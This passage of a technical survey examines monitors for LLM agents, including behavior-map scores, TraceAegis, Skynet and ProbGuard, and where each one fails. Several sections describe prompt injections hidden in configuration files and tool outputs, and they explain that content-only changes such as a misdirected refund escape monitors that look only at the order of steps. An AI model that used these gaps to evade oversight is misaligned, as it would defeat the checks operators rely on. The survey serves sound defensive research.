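A directly-follows graph with probabilities is a Markov chain, so it predicts the next step from the current node alone. If the refund agent checks the policy, emails the customer a question and then pays the refund, the probability the map gives the refund depends only on the email just before it, not on the earlier policy check.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose testing the Markov assumption before relying on it. Their pipeline, TraceToChain, groups similar steps into states, estimates a smoothed chain that ends in success or failure, and applies two tests. One is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the chain predicts. The other uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for each parameter. It compares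 a chain that remembers one step with a chain that remembers two:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that a chain gives to the data, k is its number of parameters, and the subscripts show how many steps each chain remembers. If ΔAIC is positive, the longer memory doesn't improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. TraceToChain accepts a one-step chain only if it passes both tests.

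The two tests catch different problems. Tran-Truong and Le generated 30 artificial sets of traces from a chain with a memory of one step, and the combined test correctly accepted all of them. On another 15 sets, generated from a process with a memory of two steps, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none and AIC rejected all. So a chain can predict run lengths very well and still be wrong about which steps lead to which, an error that checking only run lengths could easily miss.

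These experiments don't show whether real agents pass. Tran-Truong and Le also tested the pipeline on new traces imitating seven agent frameworks, and all seven passed, but the traces came from artificial Markov chains. The researchers say this checks the method and doesn't show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

Cho and colleagues used real traces to estimate how uncertain the next step remains after the previous one, two or three steps are known. The figures are in bits; one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

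| Collection | No context | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The previous step removes most of the uncertainty that any of these contexts can remove. In SWE-agent, though, a second step removes a quarter of what remains, so the agent's activities aren't strictly Markov. The rise for Mind2Web is an estimation error, because more context can't increase the true uncertainty.

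Prediction on new traces leads to the same conclusion. On SWE-agent, the one-step map had a cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error per step, where lower is better) of 1.07 bits, and a simple statistical model that also used the seven previous steps reached 0.69. A small neural network with up to 50 steps of context reached about 0.51, although on a different split of the data. The map's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among 2.1 equally likely steps, compared with 1.4 for the neural network.

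A longer memory divides the data among more contexts. With 24 activities, there are 24 possible contexts of one step but 576 of two steps. Dividing the data too finely can make predictions worse. RPNI's model, with 59,510 states, predicted SWE-agent's next step less accurately than a model that ignored context entirely. A longer memory doesn't necessarily make a better monitor either, since adding a second step of context slightly worsened Cho and colleagues' predictions of which runs would fail. If only one fact about the past matters, such as whether the agent has checked the policy, a predicate can carry that fact forward while dividing the data much less than a longer memory of everything would.

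### Does the map belong to the tools or to the model?

The perfect replay scores on tau2-bench don't show that an operator could keep the old map after replacing an agent's language model, because the map tested there was built from records of all four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

Cho and colleagues also ran a more informative test, replaying one model's traces on a map learned from another. Average fitness was 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, compared with at least 0.999 when the map and traces came from the same model. These high scores suggest that the tools and tasks determine most of the map's edges, but they may not be high enough for a monitor that flags every unknown transition. Airline runs average about 25 steps, so a fitness of 0.962 means that about one step per run doesn't fit the map, although these steps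 may be concentrated in a minority of runs. All four models also faced the same tasks with the same tools, so the test doesn't show how much the map would change with different tasks or tools.

Zhao and colleagues found clear differences between models in a much larger sample of 80 models and 50 harnesses (a harness is the software that runs a model as an agent). A language model labeled each step with kinds of behavior, such as planning or analysis. The researchers used these labels to calculate 211 features of each run, including how often one kind of behavior followed another. They then statistically removed the average effects of the task and the harness, and kept only features that were stable for a given model, consistent across tasks, and different between models.

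Thirty-one of the 211 features passed. Two traits accounted for most of what these features had in common. One is a tendency to return to planning after each evaluation or decision, and the other is a tendency to return to analysis after each action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the models that planned most, and GPT-5.1 planned least. These are differences in transitions, which are what a behavior map records. The differences may be small, since a feature could pass if the model accounted for just 10% of the remaining variation.

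The two findings are compatible, partly because they concern different nodes. Cho and colleagues mostly used tool names as nodes, and an agent can only call the tools it has. Zhao and colleagues used kinds of behavior that a labeler identifies in the model's text, which the model can vary more freely. Even with tool names as nodes, Cho and colleagues found that models differed in how often they took each transition. An operator who changes the model can therefore expect to keep most of the edges of a tool-based map, but should re-estimate the transition probabilities from new traces. If the nodes are subgoals, the edges may need to be relearned too.

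## How does the monitor score a new run, and does unusual mean unsafe?

A monitor decides whether to flag a run by scoring it and comparing the score with a threshold. Two common scores, replay fitness and surprise, depend only on the order of the steps. Other checks examine the details of the steps, such as which account receives a refund.

### Replay fitness

Cho and colleagues define the fitness of a run as *k*/*T*, where *T* is the number of steps and *k* is the number that the monitor can follow on the map. The monitor starts at the first node and moves along one edge for each step it can follow. If the current node has no edge for a step, the monitor can stay there and try the next step.

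The refund agent's usual run has five steps, counting the end of the run: look-up, policy check, refund, email, end. The monitor can follow all five on the map, so the run's fitness is 5/5. If the agent skips the policy check, the run has four steps, and the monitor can't follow the refund because the map has no edge from look-up to refund. The monitor stays at the look-up and can follow the email and the end from there, so the run's fitness is 3/4.

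Fitness does not depend on how often the agent has used an edge. A run that goes straight from the look-up to the email gets a perfect score, even though only one in ten recorded runs did that.

### Surprise, worked through

Surprise does use these frequencies. The score of a run is its cross-entropy, the average surprise of its steps:

*H* = −(1/*T*) × Σ log₂ P(*a*ₜ | *q*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the step at time *t* and *q*ₜ is the node where the agent was just before it. With the add-one smoothing introduced earlier, the usual run gets these values:

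| Transition | Probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| start to look-up | 101/105 = 0.962 | 0.056 |
| look-up to policy check | 91/105 = 0.867 | 0.206 |
| policy check to refund | 61/95 = 0.642 | 0.639 |
| refund to email | 61/65 = 0.938 | 0.092 |
| email to end | 101/105 = 0.962 | 0.056 |

The total is 1.05 bits over five steps, or about 0.21 bits a step. In the run without the policy check, the jump from look-up to refund has a surprise of 6.71 bits. The other three steps together add 0.20 bits, so the average over four steps is about 1.73 bits a step.

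The same arithmetic gives scores for other runs:

| Run | Fitness | Average surprise | Highest surprise | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual refund | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.64 | no |
| Usual refund, but to the wrong account | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.64 | yes |
| Refusal after the policy check | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.62 | no |
| Email right after the look-up | 1.00 | 1.12 | 3.25 | no |
| Look-up repeated after a timeout, then a usual refund | 0.83 | 1.29 | 6.71 | no |
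| Refund without a policy check | 0.75 | 1.73 | 6.71 | yes |

A threshold of 1.5 bits would flag the skipped check and none of the four harmless runs. But no threshold can flag the refund to the wrong account without also flagging every ordinary refund, because it is identical to them on the map.

The margin between the repeated look-up and the skipped check is also fragile. Each run contains one transition that the map has never recorded, and both transitions have the same surprise. The repeated look-up scores lower only because its run is longer, so the average spreads the surprise over more steps. In a run of 100 steps, one such transition would raise the average by less than 0.07 bits. A monitor can avoid this dilution by using the highest surprise in the run instead of the average, but then these two runs get the same score.

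### What a better score would need

Surprise measures how unlikely a run is for an agent that is working normally. It leaves out how likely the same run would be if something had gone wrong. Cho and colleagues analyze a score that includes both. Suppose there is one set of transition probabilities, P⁺, for successful runs and another, P⁻, for failed ones. Subtracting a run's average surprise under P⁻ from its average surprise under P⁺ gives

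(1/*T*) × Σ log₂ [P⁻(*a*ₜ | *q*ₜ) / P⁺(*a*ₜ | *q*ₜ)]

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, averaged over the steps. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based on the likelihood ratio has the highest possible recall for a given false positive rate. The result assumes that runs follow the two Markov chains.

A monitor that has learned only from normal runs can estimate P⁺ but not P⁻. Ranking steps by surprise alone is equivalent to assuming that an agent in a harmful run picks every possible step with equal probability. This describes most harmful runs poorly, because an agent that follows a planted instruction still uses its tools purposefully. If refunds to the wrong account go through the same steps in the same order as other refunds, P⁻ and P⁺ are equal at every step, so even the ideal score based on the order of steps is zero.

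### Fitness detects novelty but not failure

In Cho and colleagues' experiments, replay fitness detected novelty very well. They replayed traces from one collection on a map learned from another, such as web-browsing traces on a coding map. Fitness fell to between 0.00 and 0.51, compared with at least 0.997 on the right map, and the AUROC was 1.000 for every pair of collections. In a harder test, they replaced 10% of a trace's steps with random steps from the same collection, and fitness still distinguished altered traces from the originals with an AUROC of at least 0.917.

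But fitness predicted which runs would fail no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. The maps contained the transitions of both successful and failed runs, so nearly every new run fit, whatever its outcome.

Cho and colleagues got much better results by giving a classifier more information. They calculated five features from surprise: the average, maximum, lowest transition probability, share of highly surprising steps, and change from the first half of the run to the second. For each node, they also recorded how often the agent visited it, the length of the messages there, and how often errors occurred. The classifier, which combined many small decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.941 on tau2-bench telecom, 0.903 on the web tasks of WebArena, and 0.799 on SWE-agent. Its lowest AUROC on the nine labeled collections was 0.703, on SWE-smith.

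The researchers trained the classifier on runs labeled with their outcomes, so it could learn which unusual features go with failure and which are harmless. The results therefore don't show how well a monitor can do by looking for novelty alone. An operator who wants the same performance also needs labeled failures, and the main attraction of a learned map is that it doesn't require them.

Cho and colleagues also tested an anomaly score that doesn't need labels. It combines missing transitions, unusual amounts of time spent at each node, unusual endings, excess loops and unusual length. Its AUROC was 0.747 on SWE-agent and 0.653 on SWE-smith, which is better than chance but well below the best classifiers. All ten of the most anomalous SWE-agent runs had failed, but so had more than 80% of that collection. On SWE-smith, only two of the top ten had failed, slightly fewer than expected if the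 runs were picked at random.

Cross-entropy alone, which uses only transition probabilities, gave inconsistent results. Its AUROC was 0.719 on SWE-smith but 0.452 on SWE-agent, where failed runs scored lower than successful ones slightly more often than not.

### Failure is not the same as harm

Most of these labels record whether the agent completed its task. A coding agent that never fixes the bug has failed but may have done no damage, and an agent can complete its task by doing something it shouldn't.

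*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the only collection with safety labels. It contains 1,000 traces generated with language models that simulated the user, the tools and the agent. Many come in pairs built from the same scenario, with an unsafe version in which the agent mishandles the risk, for example by obeying an instruction hidden in a tool's output, and a safe version in which the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly. After five people reviewed the whole set, 503 traces were labeled safe and 497 unsafe. GPT-5.4 classified only 73.7% of the traces correctly, even when it read each one in full.

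Cho and colleagues' classifier reached an AUROC of 0.894 on ATBench, but it's unclear how much of this came from the order of steps. A simpler classifier reached 0.553 using only the frequency of each kind of step. Another reached 0.703 using the run's length and variety, together with measures of how transitions differ between safe and unsafe runs. The best classifier also used message lengths and error rates, which in synthetic traces may partly reflect how the unsafe versions were written. It was also a more powerful type of classifier, so the features can't explain the whole gap.

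### A high F1 can hide a useless monitor

Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that stops runs early when they seem bound to fail. It flags a run when the agent repeats itself too much, using thresholds for the share of the run spent in cycles and the number of different nodes visited. On SWE-agent, it had a precision of 85.9%, a recall of 95.5% and an F1 of 0.904. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, and is high only if both are high.

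The monitor's F1 of 0.904 is lower than it would have been if the monitor had flagged every run. Because 84.3% of the runs failed, flagging them all would have given a precision of 84.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.914. The reported precision and recall also imply that the monitor flagged about 84% of the successful runs, so it did little to distinguish them from the failed ones.

On SWE-smith, the monitor caught every failure, but only 16% of its flags were correct, the same precision as flagging every run. It was more useful on tau2-bench airline, where its precision was 1.27 times the share of runs that failed. Unlike precision, AUROC doesn't change with the proportion of failures. Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.66 for map features on SWE-agent a quarter of the way through a run, close to when the monitor usually flags a run.

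### TraceAegis: adding conditions to the map

The refund to the wrong account can show up only in the contents of a step. Liu and colleagues' detector, TraceAegis, checks those contents as well as the order of tool calls.

The algorithm first sorts the tools into levels. Each tool starts at the earliest position it has had in any recorded run. The algorithm then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all runs. If two tools have appeared in both orders, they end up on the same level. In the hospital agent, the tool that supplies the list of symptom keywords and the tool that recommends departments occupy the first two levels. The tools for orthopedics, psychiatry and the other departments share the third.

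TraceAegis then cuts each run into execution units, short paths that go down through the levels. A run that consults orthopedics and then psychiatry becomes two units, one ending in each department. This leaves far fewer patterns to learn. The hospital agent has tools for 18 departments, so there are 18 × 17 = 306 ordered ways to visit two of them, but these contain only 18 different units. A run with an unfamiliar combination of departments doesn't cause an alarm if each unit is familiar.

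Next, a language model writes a rule for each recorded unit, giving the conditions that led to the action. One unit might yield "knee pain leads to orthopedics" and another "arm pain leads to orthopedics". The model merges rules for the same sequence of tools, so either symptom justifies the referral.

When a new run arrives, TraceAegis divides it into units and flags it if any unit has never occurred before. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares their contents with the conditions. This second check would catch the foot-pain patient sent to the ear, nose and throat department.

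The conditions are fairly loose, since two sets match if they have at least one item with a similar meaning, and extra items don't count against a run. The published examples are also lists of acceptable values, which suit symptoms better than bank accounts because every customer has a different account. A useful rule for the refund agent would have to compare two values, such as the account that paid for the order and the account that receives the refund.

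The levels suit agents with a fixed workflow. If a coding agent goes back and forth between searching and editing, the algorithm puts both tools on the same level and no longer records their order.

### How well TraceAegis worked

Liu and colleagues tested the hospital agent and an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces had new sequences of tool calls, caused by improper requests or malicious tool outputs. The other half were supposed to follow familiar sequences with the wrong content, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

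The TraceAegis paper tests the system with five language models and compares it with the same models judging the traces without its rules. The table shows F1 scores.

| Language model | Hospital, model alone | Hospital, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
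| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

TraceAegis improved every model's score. On the purchasing agent, it caught all 150 new sequences with each of the five models. It caught fewer of the familiar sequences with the wrong content, between 64 and 130 of 150. The rules still helped a great deal with these. GPT-OSS-120B caught only 13 of them on its own and 130 with TraceAegis.

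The scores are consistent with test sets of about 300 benign and 300 abnormal runs. That would mean TraceAegis flagged about 3% of the hospital agent's benign runs with DeepSeek-V3 and 36% with Gemma. Precision is also higher on such a balanced test than it would be if abnormal runs were rare.

Liu and colleagues then removed one component at a time. With DeepSeek-V3, F1 on the hospital agent fell from 0.965 to 0.908 without the conditions and to 0.756 without the levels. With GPT-OSS-120B, removing the levels reduced F1 from 0.948 to 0.499, far below the model's score with no rules. Without levels, the language model had to summarize whole runs, and it mixed up the symptoms for different departments, which made the rules wrong.

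The small loss from removing the conditions is puzzling because half of the abnormal runs were supposed to have a normal order. DeepSeek-V3 still caught 91.7% of all abnormal runs. The model may have evaluated the content without written conditions, or these runs may have differed in other ways. They averaged 6.6 tool calls on the hospital agent, compared with 4.7 for benign runs.

TraceAegis was also tested at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The agent normally collects context, preprocesses it, analyzes the code, verifies its findings at runtime and then writes a report. The company's red team, which plays the attacker, created 140 runs with abnormal paths, and TraceAegis detected 132 of them, or 94.3%. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying the results. No single step looked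 malicious, but the steps were out of order, which is the kind of violation a map can detect. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the company's ordinary runs TraceAegis flagged.

### When the attack is in the content

TraceAegis relies on a language model to interpret content, but a classifier can also learn from the text directly. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much this improves detection. Its main data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks involving calendars, files, databases and similar tools. The benchmark supplied 605 harmless runs and 3,797 runs in which an attacker had changed a tool's input, its output, or both.

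Zavrak represented each run as a graph of tool calls and trained classifiers on two kinds of information. The metadata was the tool's name, the length of its response and a numerical code computed from its arguments. The content was the arguments and responses, converted to embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings). The same type of classifier had an AUROC of 0.640 on metadata and 0.917 on content.

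The graph itself added little. A neural network that ignored the connections between calls reached 0.896. An ensemble of decision trees that used only the average and maximum of the embeddings reached 0.975, the best result on these data. In RAS-Eval, the attacks mostly change the contents of calls and leave the choice and order of tools largely unchanged, so a map of tool names has little to detect. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) similarly attributes the weakness of older general-purpose anomaly detectors on agent traces to their failure to detect differences in meaning.

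Even with the content, small changes were hard to detect. In one test, recall was 0.869 when the attacker had altered both inputs and outputs, but only 0.368 when the attacker had altered just the inputs. Replacing one file path or document number with another hardly changes the meaning of the text. Sending a refund to the wrong account is the same kind of change, because it replaces one account number with another.

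Like Cho and colleagues' best results, Zavrak's depend on labeled examples. Also, all the attacked runs came from a single language model, while the harmless ones came from eight. Zavrak notes that a classifier could therefore partly be recognizing that model's writing style.

The study also shows that splitting runs at random can inflate a monitor's score. When Zavrak did this, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the metadata AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898. The classifier could recognize tasks by the tools they used. The same problem may affect some of Cho and colleagues' results, since they split their traces at random and the four models on tau2-bench worked on the same tasks. Part of the 0.941 on telecom could come from recognizing which tasks are difficult.

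### Skynet: learning from benign runs alone

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether unusual means unsafe, because its detector never trains on attacks or failures. The detector was trained on 4,494 benign runs from household tasks, science experiments and online shopping.

Skynet turns a run into a graph. Each node is a step, and it records the role of whoever acted, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. The edges show which step came next, which agent delegated work to another, and where data went. Two neural networks, one using the steps' attributes and the other using only the graph's shape, convert the graph into a list of numbers, *z*.

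To train the networks without any real anomalies, Zhang and colleagues made altered copies of benign runs. Some changes were harmless, such as swapping two independent steps. Others broke one regularity, for example by giving a step to the wrong agent, taking data from an unexpected source, leaving out a handover or extending a loop of retries. The networks learned to place harmless variants near the original and broken ones farther away. The system then groups the benign runs into 150 clusters, and the score of a new run is its squared distance from the nearest cluster center:

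*S* = minₖ ‖*z* − *c*ₖ‖²

The clusters allow for many kinds of normal behavior. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 centers with a single center, recall fell from 94.8% to 65.6% at the same false positive rate.

At a threshold that flagged 0.89% of benign test runs (5 of 562), Skynet caught all 111 anomalous runs from a benchmark of unsafe behavior and all 200 from a benchmark of ordinary agent errors. It also caught 82.7% of ATBench's 497 unsafe runs. Its recall on ATBench was lowest for prompt injections hidden in material the agent reads (74.0%) and for failures that came from the agent itself (75.6%). According to Zhang and colleagues, these runs look the most like benign ones.

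These results would be excellent for a detector that had never seen an attack, but the test has a serious flaw. All the benign runs came from one dataset and all the anomalous runs from others, so a detector could score well by recognizing that a run came from a different source, whether or not it was harmful. That was easy in Cho and colleagues' replay test, where plain fitness separated every pair of collections perfectly. The problem is smaller for the error benchmark, because two of its environments also appear in the benign data, but its runs still came from a different project.

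Zhang and colleagues tested Skynet only on ATBench's unsafe runs. ATBench also has 503 safe runs with the same kinds of scenarios and tools, so Skynet's false positive rate on those would show how much of its success comes from detecting harm rather than unfamiliar scenarios or tools.

They also ran TraceAegis on the same data. It caught 96.4% of the runs from the unsafe-behavior benchmark but only 34.6% of those from ATBench, and it flagged 3.38% of benign runs. Its high scores on two agents with orderly workflows evidently don't carry over to every kind of harmful run.

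### Harmless novelty and harmful routine

Unusual runs are often harmless, because there are many ways to do a task properly. The 377 successful runs in SWE-smith took 330 different paths, so almost any further successful run would also take a new path. A directly-follows graph accepts most of this variety, but it can't be used to judge whether a new combination of familiar steps is sensible.

Even when an unusual pattern is informative, its meaning depends on the task. Failed SWE-agent runs contained more than twice as many loops as successful ones, which fits an agent that keeps editing the same code without solving the problem. In WebArena, successful runs contained about 50% more loops than failed ones, perhaps because finding something on a website often means going back and trying another page. A monitor that treated many loops as a warning would therefore be useful for SWE-agent but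 misleading in WebArena.

Harmful runs can look normal even when nobody is deliberately imitating normal behavior. The attacks in RAS-Eval worked mainly through altered content, and Skynet classified about a quarter of the hidden prompt injections in ATBench as normal. So unusual doesn't mean unsafe, and a score based on the order of steps can detect only harm that changes that order. Such harm is still worth monitoring for, since it includes skipped checks and reports written before verification.

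Adding content to the map lets the monitor detect more harm, but it also creates new ways for a harmless run to be unusual. If the refund agent's monitor compared the account that paid with the account that receives the money, it would catch the misdirected refund. It would also flag a harmless refund to a customer who asks for the money on a new card because the old one has expired.

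## Can the map give warning before harm is done?

A monitor calculates replay fitness and surprise from steps that the agent has already taken or requested. That can be early enough if the monitor sits between the refund agent and its tools, where it can hold back a refund that skipped the policy check. But other harm builds up over several ordinary steps. *Pro²Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) describes a household robot that picks up a metal knife, puts it in a microwave and turns the microwave on. None of these steps is alarming by itself, and the best time to warn is when the robot puts the knife in, before it turns the microwave on.

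To warn before harm is done, a monitor needs a definition of harm and an estimate of whether the run is heading toward it. A learned map of normal behavior doesn't include a definition of harm. Runtime verification starts with one, and shielding adds a model of what can happen next.

### Checking a stated requirement

Runtime verification compares a running system with a formal requirement. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the trace as it grows and gives one of three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the requirement, "false" if none does, and "?" if some do and others don't.

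Suppose the shop requires the agent to check the policy before paying any refund. After the look-up, the verdict is "?". If the policy check comes next, the verdict becomes permanently "true", because nothing the agent does later can break this requirement. If the refund comes next, the verdict becomes permanently "false".

For some requirements, the monitor can never reach a verdict. One example is the requirement that an agent which runs forever must keep returning to its inbox. Any finite record is compatible with both outcomes, since the agent may or may not return after the record ends. Safety requirements don't have this problem because, by definition, every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

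Classical runtime verification needs no model of the system, because it allows for any next event. This makes it widely usable but delays the verdict. The robot could still take the knife out of the microwave, so the verdict remains "?" until the microwave is on. A model that rules out some continuations can allow an earlier verdict. If the robot always started the microwave after closing the door, the monitor could give the verdict "false" when the door closed. Agents are rarely that predictable, but a map with probabilities can replace the "?" with an estimate of how likely a violation is.

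### Shielding

A shield uses a model to prevent violations of a requirement. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) designed shields for agents that learn by trial and error. Their shield blocks any action after which it could no longer guarantee safety. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 liter flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 95 liters would not break a rule immediately, but 6 liters could flow in before the valve may close again, and the tank would overflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 liters.

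Alshiekh and colleagues calculate such limits by treating the problem as a game in which the agent chooses an action and its surroundings then produce the worst possible outcome. A state belongs to the winning region if the agent has an action that keeps it in the region whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows only these actions. It can give the agent a list of them in advance, or let the agent choose freely and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement works even if the agent has no information about the shield.

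Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation and blocks no more than it has to, provided the model of the surroundings is correct. The model can be coarse, but it has to include everything that might happen. A learned map leaves out whatever didn't happen in the recorded runs, so it can't simply replace a shield's model.

The two also differ in how they model the agent. The game allows the agent any action, so it identifies states from which even a careful agent couldn't guarantee safety. The probabilities in a Markov chain learned from traces reflect the agent's habits, so the chain can estimate how likely harm is if the agent carries on as usual. If an agent could still act safely but often doesn't, the chain can give a warning where the game would not.

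### Calculating the risk

Once a requirement marks some nodes of the map as harmful, the probability of reaching them follows from the transition probabilities. This is called a reachability calculation. Take a household robot that must not stay away from the kitchen too long while the stove is on, and suppose its traces give these probabilities:

| Present state | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
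| stove on, robot in the kitchen | no change | 0.80 |
| stove on, robot in the kitchen | stove off (safe) | 0.15 |
| stove on, robot in the kitchen | robot away | 0.05 |
| stove on, robot away | robot back in the kitchen | 0.70 |
| stove on, robot away | away too long (hazard) | 0.30 |

Let *k* be the probability that the run eventually reaches the hazard from the kitchen, and *a* the same probability once the robot is away. Each is an average over the possible next states:

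*k* = 0.80*k* + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05*a*

*a* = 0.70*k* + 0.30 × 1

The first equation gives *k* = *a*/4. Putting this into the second gives *a* = 0.175*a* + 0.30, so *a* = 0.30/0.825 = 4/11, or about 36%, and *k* = 1/11, or about 9%.

A monitor that looked for unusual steps would rate the safe ending as more suspicious than the dangerous one. The step into the hazard has a probability of 0.30, which gives it a surprise of only 1.7 bits, while turning the stove off has a surprise of 2.7 bits.

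The probability of staying safe is 10/11 in the kitchen and 7/11 once the robot is away. If a monitor raises an alarm when this probability falls below a threshold, the threshold determines both how early the alarm comes and how many harmless runs set it off. The table covers runs in which the robot turns on the stove.

| Threshold | When the alarm comes | Harmless runs flagged | Average warning |
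|---|---|---|---|
| up to 7/11 (0.64) | at the hazard itself | 0% | none |
| above 7/11, up to 10/11 (0.91) | when the robot leaves | 17.5% | 2.3 steps |
| above 10/11 | when the stove is on | 100% | 7.3 steps |

Of 1,100 such runs, the robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on in 275, and 100 of these end in the hazard. An alarm when the robot leaves therefore comes before every hazard, but it also flags 175 of the 1,000 harmless runs. The warning is short, because in more than four out of five hazardous runs the hazard comes on the next step. An alarm in the kitchen adds five steps of warning on average, but it goes off every time the robot cooks.

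### ProbGuard

Wang and Sun's monitor, renamed ProbGuard in a 2026 revision, applies this calculation to agents. It defines its states using predicates from the requirement. For the stove, these are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the robot has been away longer than the limit. ProbGuard then counts the transitions between states in recorded runs to estimate a smoothed Markov chain. Transitions that the operator has ruled out as impossible keep a probability of zero.

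While the agent works, a program called a model checker solves equations like the ones above to find the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this probability is below the operator's threshold, ProbGuard intervenes. In its version for language-model agents, it adds a warning to the prompt. The warning contains the safety rule, the current state and the predicted transition that triggered it, and the agent then decides what to do. ProbGuard can also stop the run or call a person.

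In Wang and Sun's chain for the fork and the microwave, the probability of reaching the dangerous state is 4% at the start of the task and rises to 34% when the robot puts the fork into the microwave. If the alarm is set to go off above 5%, it goes off two steps before the dangerous state, while the robot can still take the fork out.

The calculation takes about 430 milliseconds for the household agent, but the chain doesn't change during a run, so ProbGuard can calculate the answer for every state in advance. Looking up an answer then takes 28 milliseconds or less for chains of up to 16 states, which is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to choose an action.

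Someone has to define the harmful state for ProbGuard but doesn't have to list the routes that lead to it. This works best when the harm has already occurred in the recorded runs. If it hasn't, the estimated risk depends heavily on the smoothing. For example, if a state has three possible successors and one of them never occurred in 30 visits, add-one smoothing estimates that successor's probability as 1/33, or about 3%, whether the true probability is one in ten or one in a million.

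### Warnings on the road

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard in a simulator with Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and uses no language model. Several of the traffic rules have deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds of seeing a yellow light and a stop line ahead. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. The countdown starts when the rule applies and ends if the car stops. If it runs out, the car has broken the rule.

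The table shows the average number of seconds between the alarm and the violation that followed. A higher threshold is stricter. The last row gives the false positive rate on safe runs.

| Scenario | Rule | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop at yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2 | stop at red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3 | no collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
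| 4 | stop at red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5 | stop at red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6 | no collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7 | yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Safe runs | false positive rate | 0% | 75% | 100% |

ProbGuard warned of every violation at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, it did so up to 15.84 seconds ahead without flagging any safe run. The 2025 abstract reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but that figure comes from a threshold of 0.7, at which ProbGuard flagged every safe scenario, so the longer warning time is not evidence of better prediction.

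The results at 0.3 are also uneven. In three of the seven scenarios, the average warning was less than a second. Each check took about 0.1 seconds, and Wang and Sun suggest checking every 0.5 to 1 second, so warnings of 0.01 or 0.34 seconds are too short to be useful. The safe runs came from only six kinds of scenario, including pedestrian crossings and lane changes, so the 0% rate there doesn't show how often the alarm would go off in months of ordinary driving.

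Wang and Sun compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule in units such as speed or distance. At its strictest setting, REDriver warned 3.53 seconds ahead in scenario 4 and 8.04 seconds ahead in scenario 5. Compared with REDriver at this setting, ProbGuard at 0.3 warned earlier in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. Without false positive rates for REDriver, the comparison doesn't show which monitor is better.

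The training data probably contributes to the jump in false positives. Wang and Sun learned each chain from scenarios designed to produce violations. In a difficult left turn, for instance, the chain gave a slow-moving car a 47% risk of collision even with no vehicle or pedestrian in its way. The probability of staying safe was therefore 53%, already below a threshold of 0.7. With another vehicle ahead that had priority, the risk of collision rose to 57%. The chain ranks these two situations sensibly, but its collision probabilities are far too high for ordinary traffic.

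### What thirty traces can support

Wang and Sun also prove a guarantee for ProbGuard. With enough traces, the estimated probability of a violation is close to the true one with high confidence. They calculate how many traces this takes for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence:

| Test | Traces used per chain | Traces the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 30 | 530 to 100,000 |
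| Driving | 30 | 185 to 1,016 |

So the guarantee doesn't apply to the chains in the experiments. Wang and Sun acknowledge this and say they wanted to find out whether a small sample would already give useful warnings.

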